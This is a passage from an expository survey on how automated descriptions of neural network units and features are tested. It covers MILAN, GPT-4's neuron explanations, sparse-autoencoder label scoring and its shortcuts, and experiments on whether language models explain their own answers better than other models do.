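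One unit in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Suppose people who saw its images would write "animals" 10% of the time and "grass near animals" 4% of the time, while for units in general the figures are 5% and 0.04%. Without the second term, "animals" would score higher. With λ at 0.2, "grass near animals" scores −1.65, slightly higher than −1.70 for "animals". A λ of 1 would favour the more specific description much more strongly, but it also penalises common words such as "the" and tends to produce clumsy text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore chose 0.2 and considered only descriptions to which the captioning network gave a high probability.

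The target model affects MILAN's descriptions only by determining which images and regions MILAN receives. MILAN was trained to write what people would write about those images and regions.

### Agreement with people

The workers often disagreed. For one unit, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. The workers' average agreement was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the vision model.

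To test MILAN, the researchers trained it without one network's units, then compared its descriptions of those units with the human ones. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks. An older method that picks one-word labels from a fixed list scored 0.21 to 0.25. The captioning network without the subtracted term scored 0.27 to 0.34, so the subtraction helped.

MILAN's descriptions therefore scored higher when compared with people's than people's did when compared with one another. This may be because MILAN writes safer descriptions. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words in total, while people's averaged 4.5 words and used 4,600. The scores may also not be comparable, for instance if the calculation matched MILAN's description with the closest of the three human ones.

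Hernandez and colleagues present these scores as a check on the trained models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable. They are right to be cautious, because a system can score well just by being good at describing pictures. In *DeVil*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) trained two other systems on the same human descriptions: their own method, designed to explain a vision model's activations, and an ordinary image captioner. Their method had an average BERTScore of 0.382 and the captioner 0.381, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. Their method beat the captioner more clearly on other measures, but those also compare its text with human text.

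### What the top images hide

A unit's top 15 images show only its strongest responses. Suppose a unit responds most to lakes with birds on them, and about half as much to harbours and swimming pools. In a collection of bird photographs, all 15 would probably contain birds, and a worker might write "water birds". The same unit might get the label "boats" in a collection of holiday photographs, and each label would look convincing beside its own 15 images.

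Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same problem in the language model BERT. They studied neuron 221, one of the 768 numbers that represented each sentence in their experiments, and looked at which sentences activated it most strongly in different collections of text. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and reported historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the pattern they saw there.

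The researchers then tested how common this was, using four collections with about 625,000 sentences altogether. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked it. A set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. A random direction is an arbitrary weighted sum of the 768 numbers, so nobody would expect it to mean anything in particular. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random ones. There were only 25 to 33 sets of each kind, but the contrast with random sentences is large. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

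A pattern among the sentences that most activate a neuron is usually more than a coincidence, but is poor evidence that the neuron represents what they share. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these misleading patterns partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the top ten in almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so a different group of neighbours ranks highest in each. Annotators' imagination probably adds to the effect, since one annotator found 40 patterns in 25 directions while another found 23 in 40.

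Some patterns held across datasets. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs in any one dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, which would have immediately revealed the problem with the song label for neuron 221.

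### Turning the description back into images

Another way to test a label is to see whether new images that fit it excite the unit. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) gave each description to an image generator, made 50 pictures and ran them through the target model. One of their two scores, AUC, is the chance that a random generated picture excites the unit more than a random photograph from a control set does. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

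They first tried the method on output-layer units, each of which stands for a known class. The correct class names averaged 0.98 or 0.99, and random names 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three labelling methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six models. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match images with a list of about 20,000 common English words and the dataset's class names. INVERT picks the class name whose images the unit best separates from the rest. The table gives the average AUC.

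| Target model | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Objects | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | Objects | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | Objects | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | Objects | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN did little better than guessing, although its descriptions had matched human ones more closely than the older methods' descriptions had. A description's similarity to a human one is evidently a poor guide to whether the unit responds to the thing described. Kopf and colleagues explain that comparing a label with human descriptions mainly tests how well the label fits the images that activate the unit most.

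MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator, because MILAN often wrote descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into pictures. Kopf and colleagues respond that an explanation should be understandable to people, but "white areas" is easy to understand, so a low score for it may be unfair. INVERT may have an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. All the methods generally did worse in earlier layers, where units tend to respond to simpler things that are harder to name. The comparison covers only automatic methods, so it doesn't separate MILAN's mistakes from faults in the human descriptions it learned from.

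Researchers can also test a label by removing the thing it names from an image. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to write labels, describes such a test on a scene classifier. One unit's label named a volcano, and another's named a steam train. When an image generator edited out the named object, each unit's activation fell to near zero. This is causal evidence about what activates those two units. But removing a volcano may also remove its smoke, so a unit that detected smoke could pass the same test.

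### Scores that a wrong label can pass

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how a common score can favour a wrong label. In its example, a unit responds only to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The overlap in the table is the number of images that fit the label and excite the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

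| Label | Share of exciting images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that excite the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If a unit responds to pets, people who judge labels against its top images would rate the overly broad label "animal" as highly as "pet", because all the images show animals. CoSy, which tests a label using generated images, would score the overly narrow label "dog" as highly as "pet", because pictures of dogs would activate the unit as reliably as pictures of pets in general.

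Oikarinen and colleagues turned this observation into two sanity checks. They started from records of which images matched a correct label. In one check they deleted half of the matches at random, as if the label were too narrow, and in the other they added false matches, as if it were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both checks. Of the 18 scores they tested, only five passed, including correlation and the overlap score in the table. Both of CoSy's scores failed, as did the usual practice of rating only the top images. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing a minimum requirement, not proof that a score is good.

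Correlation compares a unit's activation with the presence of the named thing across all the images, so it also includes weak responses. But people have to check far more images, which would cost about $600 per label with three raters. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, cut the estimated cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720. They used another model to choose the most informative images for raters, then corrected for the uneven selection.

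Raters also made mistakes in about 13% of judgements. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a lizard, that error rate produces about 130 false sightings for one real lizard. The researchers therefore combined several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the named thing was to appear, so a rare thing needed more than one vote. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit with a weighted list such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", was the best method overall across two vision models. It may have done well because such a list can include weaker responses that a single phrase based on the top images leaves out.

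### From a unit's label to a prediction

The tests with generated, edited and rated images all concern what excites a unit. The BERT study also gives evidence about what a unit represents, because a description that changes with the dataset can't be the neuron's whole meaning. Researchers have to intervene on the unit itself to find out what it contributes to predictions. Hernandez and colleagues did this in two experiments with MILAN's labels.

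In one experiment, researchers removed units from an image classifier 2% at a time, in an order based on the wording of the units' labels. Accuracy fell faster than with random removal when they started with units whose labels contained many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with units whose labels combined dissimilar things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". But adjectives were most common in labels for early layers, and combinations of dissimilar things were most common in labels for late layers. Damage to an early layer affects every layer after it, so the difference in accuracy may come from where the units were in the network.

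The second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained a classifier on ten kinds of object, with the correct name printed in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with a random name in the corner and 69.9% on images without this misleading text. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers removed these units one after another, starting with those whose removal did the least harm on ordinary validation images.

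Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points. The same procedure gained less than one point when it ignored the labels and ranked all the units, so the labels helped find units that made the classifier follow the text. However, the researchers needed the misleading test images to know to stop at 13. When they used only the validation images to decide, they removed eight units and gained 3.1 points. The result supports the labels as a group but doesn't confirm any single unit's label.

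Hernandez and colleagues also used MILAN to audit 12 classifiers trained on images with blurred faces. They found 142 units that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on the ordinary images. Some units seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. These findings are relevant to privacy, but the researchers didn't remove the units in this audit, so the findings don't show that any prediction depended on a face.

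The researchers came closest to explaining particular predictions with a unit whose label mentioned both animals and vehicles. The unit's connections to the output layer strongly influenced the scores for "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". This suggested that adding a vehicle to a photograph might make the classifier output "amphibian", and it did when they pasted in a military vehicle. They built these examples from only three photographs, chosen because none contained the things the unit detects. The pasted vehicle would also have activated other units, so someone would have to switch this unit off and rerun the classifier to find out whether it caused the mistake.

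## GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and later automated labels for features

Hernandez and colleagues paid crowd workers to describe about 20,000 units, but GPT-2 XL, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe every one of these neurons and score the descriptions.

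### How GPT-4 labels and scores a neuron

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The researchers ran 60,000 text excerpts of 64 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens and their activations, and wrote a short description such as "days of the week". GPT-4 received no information about the neuron's weights or its effect on GPT-2 XL's output.

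A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted ones p over all the tokens t:

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (pₜ − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the last word of "I met her on Wednesday" and 0 on the other four. With the description "days of the week", the simulator predicts 8 on "Wednesday" and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is still 1, because it ignores the scale of the predictions. If the test also includes "I saw it on Facebook", and the neuron's activation is 10 on "Facebook" but the simulator predicts 0, the correlation over the ten words drops to 0.67.

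Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored badly. The average was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores were lower in later layers. In a summary with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons weren't very interesting. It also acknowledged that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. But human descriptions scored low too, so a better writer would have solved only part of the problem. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability* that scores rose slowly with larger explainer models but fell sharply with larger target models.

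People can find these descriptions convincing even when the scores are low. Five of Lee's co-authors rated GPT-4's descriptions from 1 to 5 while looking at a display of each neuron's activations. Descriptions written with the original method averaged 4.4. The average simulation score for neurons chosen in the same way was only 0.23, although the simulator was weaker than GPT-4. The raters were probably judging how well each description fitted the text in front of them, and GPT-4 had also written the descriptions to fit the text it was shown.

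### Checking the best-scoring descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) re-examined 300 descriptions chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that GPT-4 had scored highest, at 0.8 or more.

Their observational test treats a description as a claim that the neuron activates on all the texts it describes and on no others. To check the first part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and write a sentence around each. They checked these sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. To check the second part, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, then asked GPT-3.5 whether each passage fitted the description.

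One description was "days of the week". The neuron did activate on days, but it also activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". The days that didn't activate it had no "on" before them. "Names that follow 'on'" might be a closer description, but it wouldn't cover the activation on "every Wednesday evening" among the paper's examples.

Suppose a tester has 20 sentences that name a day, and the neuron activates on 13 of them. Huang and colleagues call this share the precision, here 65%. If the neuron also activates on 13 sentences that don't name a day, then days account for 13 of the 26 sentences that activate it. This share is the recall, here 50%. The F1 score combines the two:

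F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this invented case, F1 is about 0.57. The real averages over the 300 descriptions were very similar, with a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions contain real information about their neurons. But on average, half of what activates a neuron falls outside its description, even for the 0.6% of neurons with the best scores. Within this group, descriptions with higher scores from GPT-4 didn't have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), so a user couldn't rely on the score to find the accurate descriptions.

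Some of the errors involve opposites. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point", and the neuron activated about equally on both. It may respond to the size of a change in general, but a reader of the description would expect it to distinguish small changes from large ones. Among 100 descriptions with errors of this type, at least six involved opposites. In most cases, the neuron activated on a coherent topic unrelated to the description.

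These errors can coexist with a high simulation score because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test excerpts. Five came from the neuron's top activations and five were random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half the years it names, but the score will drop only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a share q of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

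1 − (1 − q)⁵

which is about 0.5% when one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001". The description would almost always get full marks. Huang and colleagues' own test catches the error because it deliberately includes sentences with "2001".

The wording of the descriptions can also be vague. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That might cover pizza ingredients, all Italian food or both, so it is unclear which activations would count against the description. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium because its statements have exact meanings.

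### Swapping a neuron's value

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons contribute to the model's output. They used interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's value in one run with its value from another.

In one of their tasks, the model has to name the next day. After a prompt such as "Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is", GPT-2 XL continues with "Thursday". To test the "days of the week" neuron, a researcher would run the same prompt with "Monday" in place of "Wednesday" and record the neuron's activation on that word. She would then rerun the "Wednesday" prompt with the neuron's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the model gets the day from this neuron, the output should change to "Tuesday". If the model still outputs "Thursday", the neuron isn't carrying that information for this task, even if it activates on every day of the week.

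Huang and colleagues ran such tests on groups of neurons with similar descriptions. The tests covered six concepts, including numbers, verbs, places and times, with two tasks for each. For each task, they made 256 pairs of prompts, using only prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and counted how often the swap produced the expected output. They chose the neurons by the scores of relevant GPT-4 descriptions, at random, or by how well a neuron's activations picked out the relevant words in the test prompts.

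On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen using descriptions that mentioned numbers did better than chance, but still far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. Huang and colleagues conclude that picking neurons to edit at random would work about as well as using GPT-4's descriptions. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

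A lack of causal effects in these layers doesn't explain the failure. When the researchers swapped every neuron in the first layer, the output usually changed as expected, and the 20% of first-layer neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and a concept spread over so many would survive a change to any one of them, so the single-neuron result doesn't prove that the descriptions are wrong about what activates each neuron. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to descriptions of rare concepts. Only 0.3% of GPT-4's descriptions concerned time expressions, but the smallest group the researchers swapped was 1% of the neurons under comparison, so it probably included many whose descriptions had nothing to do with time.

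### From neurons to features

A direction that combines many neurons may be easier to describe than a single neuron that responds to several unrelated things. To find such directions, Bills and colleagues started with a random one, had GPT-4 describe it, and then adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions more closely. After repeated rounds, the directions found this way in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. But the procedure changes the direction to suit the description, so a high score mostly shows that the adjustment worked.

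A sparse autoencoder finds directions without using descriptions. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the target model's activations from a few features at a time. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a direction, b is a constant and zⱼ is the strength of feature j, which is zero for most features on any given token. A part called the encoder calculates the strengths from x, and another part, the decoder, holds the directions. Training in the standard version minimises

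‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Google's model Gemma-2-2B, where x has only 2,304 numbers.

Their procedure for labelling these features is typical. GPT-4o-mini received up to 15 of the sequences that most activated a feature and wrote a short label. Another copy received the label and 100 sequences, half of which activated the feature at various strengths. It judged whether each sequence would activate the feature. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing scores about 0.5. Researchers call this test "detection". In a variant called "fuzzing", the scorer sees text with some tokens marked and judges whether those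 tokens fit the label.

These tests need less compute than simulation because the scorer only has to answer yes or no, but they can miss the same errors. The 50 sequences that don't activate the feature are random, so few of them are likely to contain something that fits the label. If a feature activates only on "2000", the label "year 2000 and 2001" would again score almost as well as the correct label.

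A sensitivity test avoids this by starting from the label, as CoSy does with generated images. In SASC, a method Atkinson and Feucht describe, a language model writes new text to fit a label, and the score is how much more this text activates the unit than unrelated text does. Sentences about 2001 would lower the score of the label in the example. But like CoSy, SASC can fail to detect that a label is too narrow, since nobody would write "on Facebook" to illustrate "days of the week". Each test covers only one half of Huang and colleagues' "all and only".

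### What excites a feature and what it does

Even a label that passes both halves of the test describes only the text that activates a feature. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or add one to a running count of sentences. In either case, GPT-4 would describe the neuron as responding to full stops, and that description could score 1 on simulation, detection and sensitivity.

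Switching the neuron off would distinguish the two cases. In the first, the model should become less likely to start the next word with a capital. In the second, capitalisation should not change, but the model might miscount the sentences it had written. Output-based tests look for effects like these. A label for the first neuron that included its effect might be "full stops, makes a capital letter more likely". Someone who wanted to stop a model from capitalising words would need the second half of that label.

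Bills and colleagues did propose a score that involves the output, called ablation scoring. They replace a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the average difference between the model's normal probabilities and its probabilities when the predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones. D(average) is the same difference when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. A score of 1 means that using the predictions doesn't change the output. This is a stronger test than correlation because errors count more when they affect what the model writes. But ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

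Yet ablation scoring doesn't test whether a description explains the neuron's effect. A simulator that exactly predicted the activations of either full-stop neuron would score 1, even if the description was just "full stops". The rest of the model would still produce the neuron's effect on the output, whatever the description left out.

### Labels for features with random parts

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding the directions that the target model uses. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations made by combining 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

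Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so the researchers compared normal autoencoders with versions that had random parts. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point during training. Its labels scored 0.88 on detection (0.87 in the paper's abstract), against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. In a test of causal editing, which swaps feature strengths between tokens such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change one fact without disturbing others, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the fully trained version 0.72.

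Korznikov and colleagues rightly conclude that high scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, but this version was less random than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 means that they are at right angles. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could stay that close and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with some unrelated direction that the target model uses. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could bring a direction much closer to one the model uses than chance would.

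The encoder, which determines when a feature activates, was also free to learn. A detection score measures how well a label predicts those activations, so the labels may have accurately described something the encoder had learned. The version with a random encoder is a better comparison for labels, because training could change a feature's activation threshold but not its encoder direction. About 30% of features in that version still had labels that scored above 0.7. This is far worse than the fully trained autoencoder, but many of the labels would look respectable to someone who didn't know that the encoder was random.

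The editing score also fell when Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, from 0.72 to between 0.55 and 0.59, depending on the type of autoencoder and the random starting directions. Training therefore does improve the features, even if the usual scores reflect the improvement poorly. They present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. A new autoencoder that clearly beat all the random versions would have better evidence in its favour.

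### Scoring a label without reading it

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found patterns that give away the answers in the data researchers use to score labels. The main example comes from Neuronpedia, a website that stores labels for features along with their test results. In its fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small, the software cuts each snippet that activates a feature to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The software usually marks the ninth token in these snippets, but almost never does in snippets that don't activate the feature.

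A rule can use this pattern and ignore both the label and the text by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Chen measured how well this works with balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of activating snippets answered "yes" + share of the others answered "no")

Balanced accuracy matters here because each feature had 20 activating snippets and only five others. Answering "yes" every time would be right in 80% of cases but would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. On 1,001 stored tests covering 500 random features, the ninth-token rule scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels scored 0.838.

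The size of the gap is uncertain because Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens it had marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. When the marks in the non-activating snippets were placed at random, the ninth-token rule scored 0.880 and won on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

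OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL have a similar weakness. The files list each neuron's top-activating excerpts before the random ones, so a rule can predict activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest. On 400 neurons, this rule had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. Chen came up with the rule after looking at the data, which inflates its score slightly, but the order of the excerpts still predicted the activations better than GPT-4's descriptions and simulator together.

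None of this shows that language models use the ninth-token rule when they score labels. Chen found only 16 snippets per scorer in which the rule gave the wrong answer, and the language models rarely made the same mistake. The risk is greater for a scorer trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored snippets, and its score fell by 63% when tested on ordinary text. A version trained without any labels reached 83% of the first model's score on held-out snippets.

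Chen also tested scorers on text cut at random points, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere. Jev, a commercial model, predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 when it had the right labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels between features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. These scorers evidently used the labels, and the labels carried information about the features. The comparison is easy to repeat, and anyone publishing a label's score could also report the scores for a shuffled label and for the best rule that ignores labels.

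### Is the feature, the label or the scorer at fault?

A low score can have several causes, which need different fixes. A neuron that activates on dates, song titles and things in pockets may have no accurate short description, in which case a better explainer won't help. If a neuron activates on names after "on" and the label is "days of the week", the explainer missed the pattern. The label could also be right while the simulator applies it badly, for example by predicting activations on the word "on" itself.

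Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part and keeping the others fixed. Lee and colleagues kept the same neurons and simulator but gave the explainer a simpler prompt, which showed the excerpt and then listed its most strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, so the explainer had caused some of the failures. With GPT-4, the change made almost no difference, and the remaining failures may come from the neurons, the simulator or limits that a new prompt can't fix.

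Units with a known function provide a more direct test of the explainer. One test of SASC used artificial units that respond to a chosen property, such as text about mathematics. SASC recovered the right description for 88% of them, and for about 67% with a lot of added noise or less suitable text. This shows that a language model can find the right description when a simple one exists. But the text that SASC searched for patterns came from the same dataset as the properties, which probably made the task easier than with real neurons.

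The scorer is also at fault in some cases, since GPT-4 was worse than people at predicting activations from a description. Chen cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), who found that the choice of text and the sample of examples affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. A researcher who compares two autoencoders using different text for each could easily mistake a difference in the text for a difference in the features.

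### Labels as hypotheses

Supporters of automated labels can accept most of these results. They see a label as a hypothesis about a neuron or feature, meant mainly to suggest what to test next. OpenAI called its GPT-4 descriptions imperfect from the start and warned that even high-scoring ones might fail on unfamiliar text, because they only describe a correlation. Huang and colleagues agree that the descriptions can help people explore hypotheses, as long as those people know the error rates.

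The other argument for automated labels is scale. OpenAI points out that inspecting neurons by hand won't work for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The research group EleutherAI estimates that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with one language model and $8,500 with another, down from about $200,000 with earlier methods. Human checking costs much more per label. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a cost of $2,160 for crowd workers to evaluate 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels in image models. At that rate, checking one label per neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $660,000, and would only test how well the labels describe what activates the neurons.

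Both arguments are good reasons to produce labels automatically, but neither justifies trusting an untested label. The hypothesis view works best when researchers use labels to narrow a search and then intervene, as Hernandez and colleagues did when they used MILAN's labels to find units that responded to text and then removed them. The labels needn't all be right for that, but they have to pick out useful candidates more often than chance. GPT-4's descriptions mostly failed to do so in Huang and colleagues' interventions. For those tasks, ranking neurons by their activations on the relevant words gave a much better shortlist without needing written descriptions.

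## One language model explaining another's answers

GPT-4's neuron descriptions explain parts of a network. A language model can also explain another model's individual answers, without access to that model's internals. Given a question and an answer, it can write fluent reasons, as the bank's explainer did for loan refusals, but it needs no special training on human explanations.

If a model has privileged access to its own reasons, its explanations of its answers should be more informative than another model's. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping the two kinds of explanation and comparing how much each helped predict the model's next answer.

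### Predicting the next answer

The experiment covered 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave a company, and explained its choices. One question described a married woman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree. She had worked in an entry-level sales job for at most two years and earned under $3,000 a month. GPT-5.2 answered that she would leave soon and gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason.

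The counterfactual input described the same woman with a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. Another language model, the predictor, received both profiles and GPT-5.2's answer to the first, and predicted GPT-5.2's answer to the second. It then predicted again after also receiving GPT-5.2's explanation. The explanation should help, because the main reason in it for leaving no longer applies, and GPT-5.2 did change its answer to no.

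Six of the seven datasets are tables with 8 to 13 features per case. The researchers paired each case with another from the same table that differed in at most two features. An older method edited one feature at a time, which produced impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties whose menopause came after 40. Pairing cases from the table avoids this. The seventh dataset consists of computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of a question and a counterfactual input, for a total of 7,000. The researchers averaged the results of five predictor models.

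### Normalised simulatability gain

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* ran an earlier counterfactual test of free-text explanations, measuring how often a model's answers matched what its explanation implied. They matched about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and this rate did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. But 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well someone could have predicted the answers with no explanation.

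Mayne and colleagues therefore measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain of 9.55 percentage points is 34.7% of the possible 27.50, so the score is 34.7%. A score of 100% means that every prediction was correct with explanations, and a negative score means that explanations made the predictions worse. Leakage-adjusted simulatability corrects for explanations that give away the answer being predicted, but here the predictor already has the original answer and must predict another.

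All 18 models scored above zero, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Dividing the improvement in accuracy by the possible improvement can change the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised accuracy by 8.1 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 7.8, but Flash scored higher (30.8% against 28.4%) because its answers were easier to predict without explanations, which left less room for improvement.

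Scores varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on questions about diabetes and 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. Models sometimes change their answer to the same question between runs, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this caps the score for Qwen 3 32B at 77.8%. It scored 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

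### Swapping the explanations

The researchers replaced the target model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. They used up to three of the best models from each family. The last column of the table shows the score with the swapped explanation divided by the score with the model's own.

| Target model's family | Own explanation | Swapped explanation | Difference in points (95% interval) | Share of gain kept |
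|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 92% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family. The difference is too consistent to put down to chance, but it is small. If predictors are right 72% of the time without an explanation, 4.3 points of normalised gain amount to about 1.2 more correct predictions in 100.

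Swapping the two models' explanations failed for the sales employee. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5.2 that she would leave, but mainly because her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. Neither had improved in the second profile, and Sonnet again answered yes. All five predictors were right about each model when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other's. Sonnet's reasons were sensible, but they misled the predictors about GPT-5.2. The averages suggest that such cases are uncommon.

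### Privileged access or shared opinions?

Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. They reason that if explanations helped only by giving the predictor some context, another model's explanation should help just as much.

Most of the target models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they could have copied reasons from that text, which no outside model received. But copying can't explain the whole advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning and their own explanations still did slightly better than outside models' explanations. In a separate comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, the advantage was 3.4 points for Sonnet and 8.9 for GPT-5.2, although the second figure is imprecise (4.5 to 13.2).

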